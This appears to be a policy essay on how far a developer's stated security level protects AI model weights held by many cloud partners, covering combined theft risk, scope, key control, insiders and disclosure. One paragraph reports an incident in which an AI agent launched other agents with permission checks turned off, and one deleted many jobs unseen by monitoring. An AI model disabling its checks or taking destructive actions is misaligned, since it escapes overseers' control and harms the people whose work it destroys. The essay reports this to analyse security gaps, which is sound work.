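The developer's share of the risk can also be small when every partner is as secure as the developer. If the developer and ten partners each carry an independent 1 percent risk, the combined risk is 10.5 percent and the developer's share is again 9 percent. Cutting the developer's own risk tenfold lowers the total to 9.7 percent. So a developer with many partners should be cautious about describing its model's protection by its own security level, even if none of the partners is weak.

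Applying the test to Habryka's figures shows why the dispute was hard to settle. The answer depends on the size of the other risks to the weights, and nobody has published an estimate of those. On the generous assumptions that all of the 6 percent chance of an attempt concerns Anthropic's weights and that half of such attempts would succeed, the yearly chance of theft by a cloud company is 3 percent. If all the other risks came to 1 percent, cloud companies would account for three quarters of the hazard, and an ASL-3 statement that left them out would be badly misleading. If the other risks came to 10 percent, the cloud companies' share would be 22 percent, and Anthropic would have more urgent things to fix.

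### When the developer is the weaker holder

In the last row of the table, the developer is the weaker holder, contrary to the usual picture. If the developer's risk is 10 percent and the partner's is 1 percent, the developer's own security level describes nearly all the risk. Withdrawing the partner's copy would lower the combined risk only from 10.9 to 10 percent, so critics who concentrate on the partner would overlook the main source of risk.

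The developer could easily be the least secure holder, because a partner may only run the model, while the developer's researchers need to train, test and alter it. Intruding AI agents went unnoticed on one of OpenAI's internal servers for eight weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents, so staff found out only because the jobs were gone. As far as anyone has reported, no weights were involved, but a thief would have tried not to delete anything and might have gone unnoticed.

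### Conditions for a stated level to hold

Suppose a model meets a security level when a given class of attackers has at most a 1 percent chance of getting a usable copy within a year. RAND doesn't define its levels with such numbers, but using one makes the requirements easier to derive. Because the overall risk P is never below the highest individual holder's risk p_i, no holder's risk from these attackers may exceed 1 percent.

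The scope must therefore cover every usable copy, including backups, checkpoints and copies lent to outside testers. A copy outside the scope can have any p_i, and a single copy at 10 percent is enough to make the statement false. The developer can leave out an encrypted copy only if neither the holder nor a thief can get it decrypted.

Each holder's controls also need to work as well as the developer's. If two people at a cloud company must approve access to the weights, but both report to an executive who wants them stolen, the rule protects the weights less than the same rule would at the developer. The controls Anthropic listed for partners in 2025 do not include limits on how much data can leave the system, which was the most distinctive measure in its own program. The list is open-ended, so partners may have had such limits anyway, but readers can't tell from it whether they did.

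Equivalent controls are still not enough if many organizations hold the weights. To keep the total risk within 1 percent, five independent holders would need individual risks averaging about 0.2 percent. A developer that adds partners must therefore tighten security at every holder, show that the risks largely overlap, or accept a lower security level for the model.

A security standard must cover the same attackers at every holder, and the word "insider" caused confusion about who is covered. A Google engineer is an outsider at Anthropic's offices but an insider at a Google data center that runs Claude. If the standard excludes insiders at each site, it covers that engineer at Anthropic's offices but not at the data center, though the engineer is no less able or willing to steal the weights there. The risk also grows with the number of people excluded. If each has an independent chance of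 one in 100,000 of stealing the weights in a year (again an invented figure), the risk is less than 0.1 percent for 75 people and 2.5 percent for 2,500. A developer can avoid the confusion by specifying the employers and roles of the people it excludes.

If the security level is meant to cover attacks by the holder's own management, the developer needs to control the keys to the weights. Otherwise the only protection is rules that the holder can change. A developer that controls the keys can stop supplying them to a holder that no longer meets the standard, although keys already released and physical attacks on the hardware remain a danger. This control may be hard to arrange on a classified network with no outside connection. If the developer can't control the keys, it depends on the holder's guards and should say so.

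Someone also has to check these protections, because a developer can be wrong about its own safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its filters for blocking help with dangerous weapons were consistent across environments. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, traffic from all the outside vendors who supply human feedback ran without the blocking biological filters from that month until April 2026. The traffic included some 133 million exchanges and involved about 50,000 people, whom only the vendors had vetted. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. A later review of the surviving transcripts found no worrying misuse. These filters limit how the model is used and don't protect its weights from theft, but a gap in a partner's weight security could last just as long if the same fault disabled the logs.

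Outside checks have so far been narrower than this would require. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of the August report, on AI systems with bad goals rather than theft. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. Its policy also provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. Neither review involves inspecting a partner's data center.

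The conditions are demanding because all five must hold: scope, equivalent controls, the same attackers, keys, and verification. An outsider who is 90 percent confident in each, and treats them as independent, can be only 59 percent confident that all five hold.

### What a statement for each model would disclose

A company-wide security level cannot reflect that one model may be at three cloud companies and another only on the developer's research network. The developer could instead make a separate statement for each set of weights, since two products can share the same weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Claude Fable 5 and the invitation-only Claude Mythos 5 share weights and differ in the filters around them. Any organization that holds Fable 5's weights therefore also holds Mythos 5's, so restricting who may use Mythos 5 does not limit where its weights are.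 Anyone who stole the weights would have them without the filters.

A useful statement would give the number of organizations with usable copies and roughly how many sites they have. It would name the attackers the protection should stop at every site and specify whether these include the holders' own technicians and executives. It would also give the lowest security level any holder meets, the copies holders can decrypt without the developer, and any exceptions in force. Finally, it would identify who checked these facts and when. The date matters because attackers improve. Anthropic expects AI to strengthen attackers faster than defenses mature, so the same controls may stop fewer of them a year later.

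Developers have reasons to keep some of this secret. A list of holders and their weaknesses would help a thief choose a target. Contracts may also forbid a developer from describing a partner's security, which is one reason Anthropic allows itself to redact its risk reports. It commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and to trying to give a brief justification. The public version of the August report lists ten controls on the weights but withholds caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. Readers therefore can't tell whether the exceptions concern a minor office system or a partner's data center.

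Leaving out the holders' names only partly hides which one is weakest. If everyone knows that a model runs at three cloud companies and the developer announces that one of them meets only SL2, thieves have just three places to try. But if the developer publishes only its own level, customers and governments may assume it applies everywhere. Publishing the number of holders, the kinds of attackers covered and the date of the last check would correct that assumption, and would help thieves much less than describing each site.

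When security details are confidential, someone has to see them and report a conclusion. Anthropic's policy has a procedure that could be adapted for this. Outside reviewers receive a nearly complete version of a risk report and publish their opinion of it, including whether the redactions were reasonable. But the full procedure is mandatory only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research, or when the trust that oversees the company asks for a review. Anthropic also looks for reviewers with expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, while judging a partner's security would require people who know data centers, and the partner would have to give them access.
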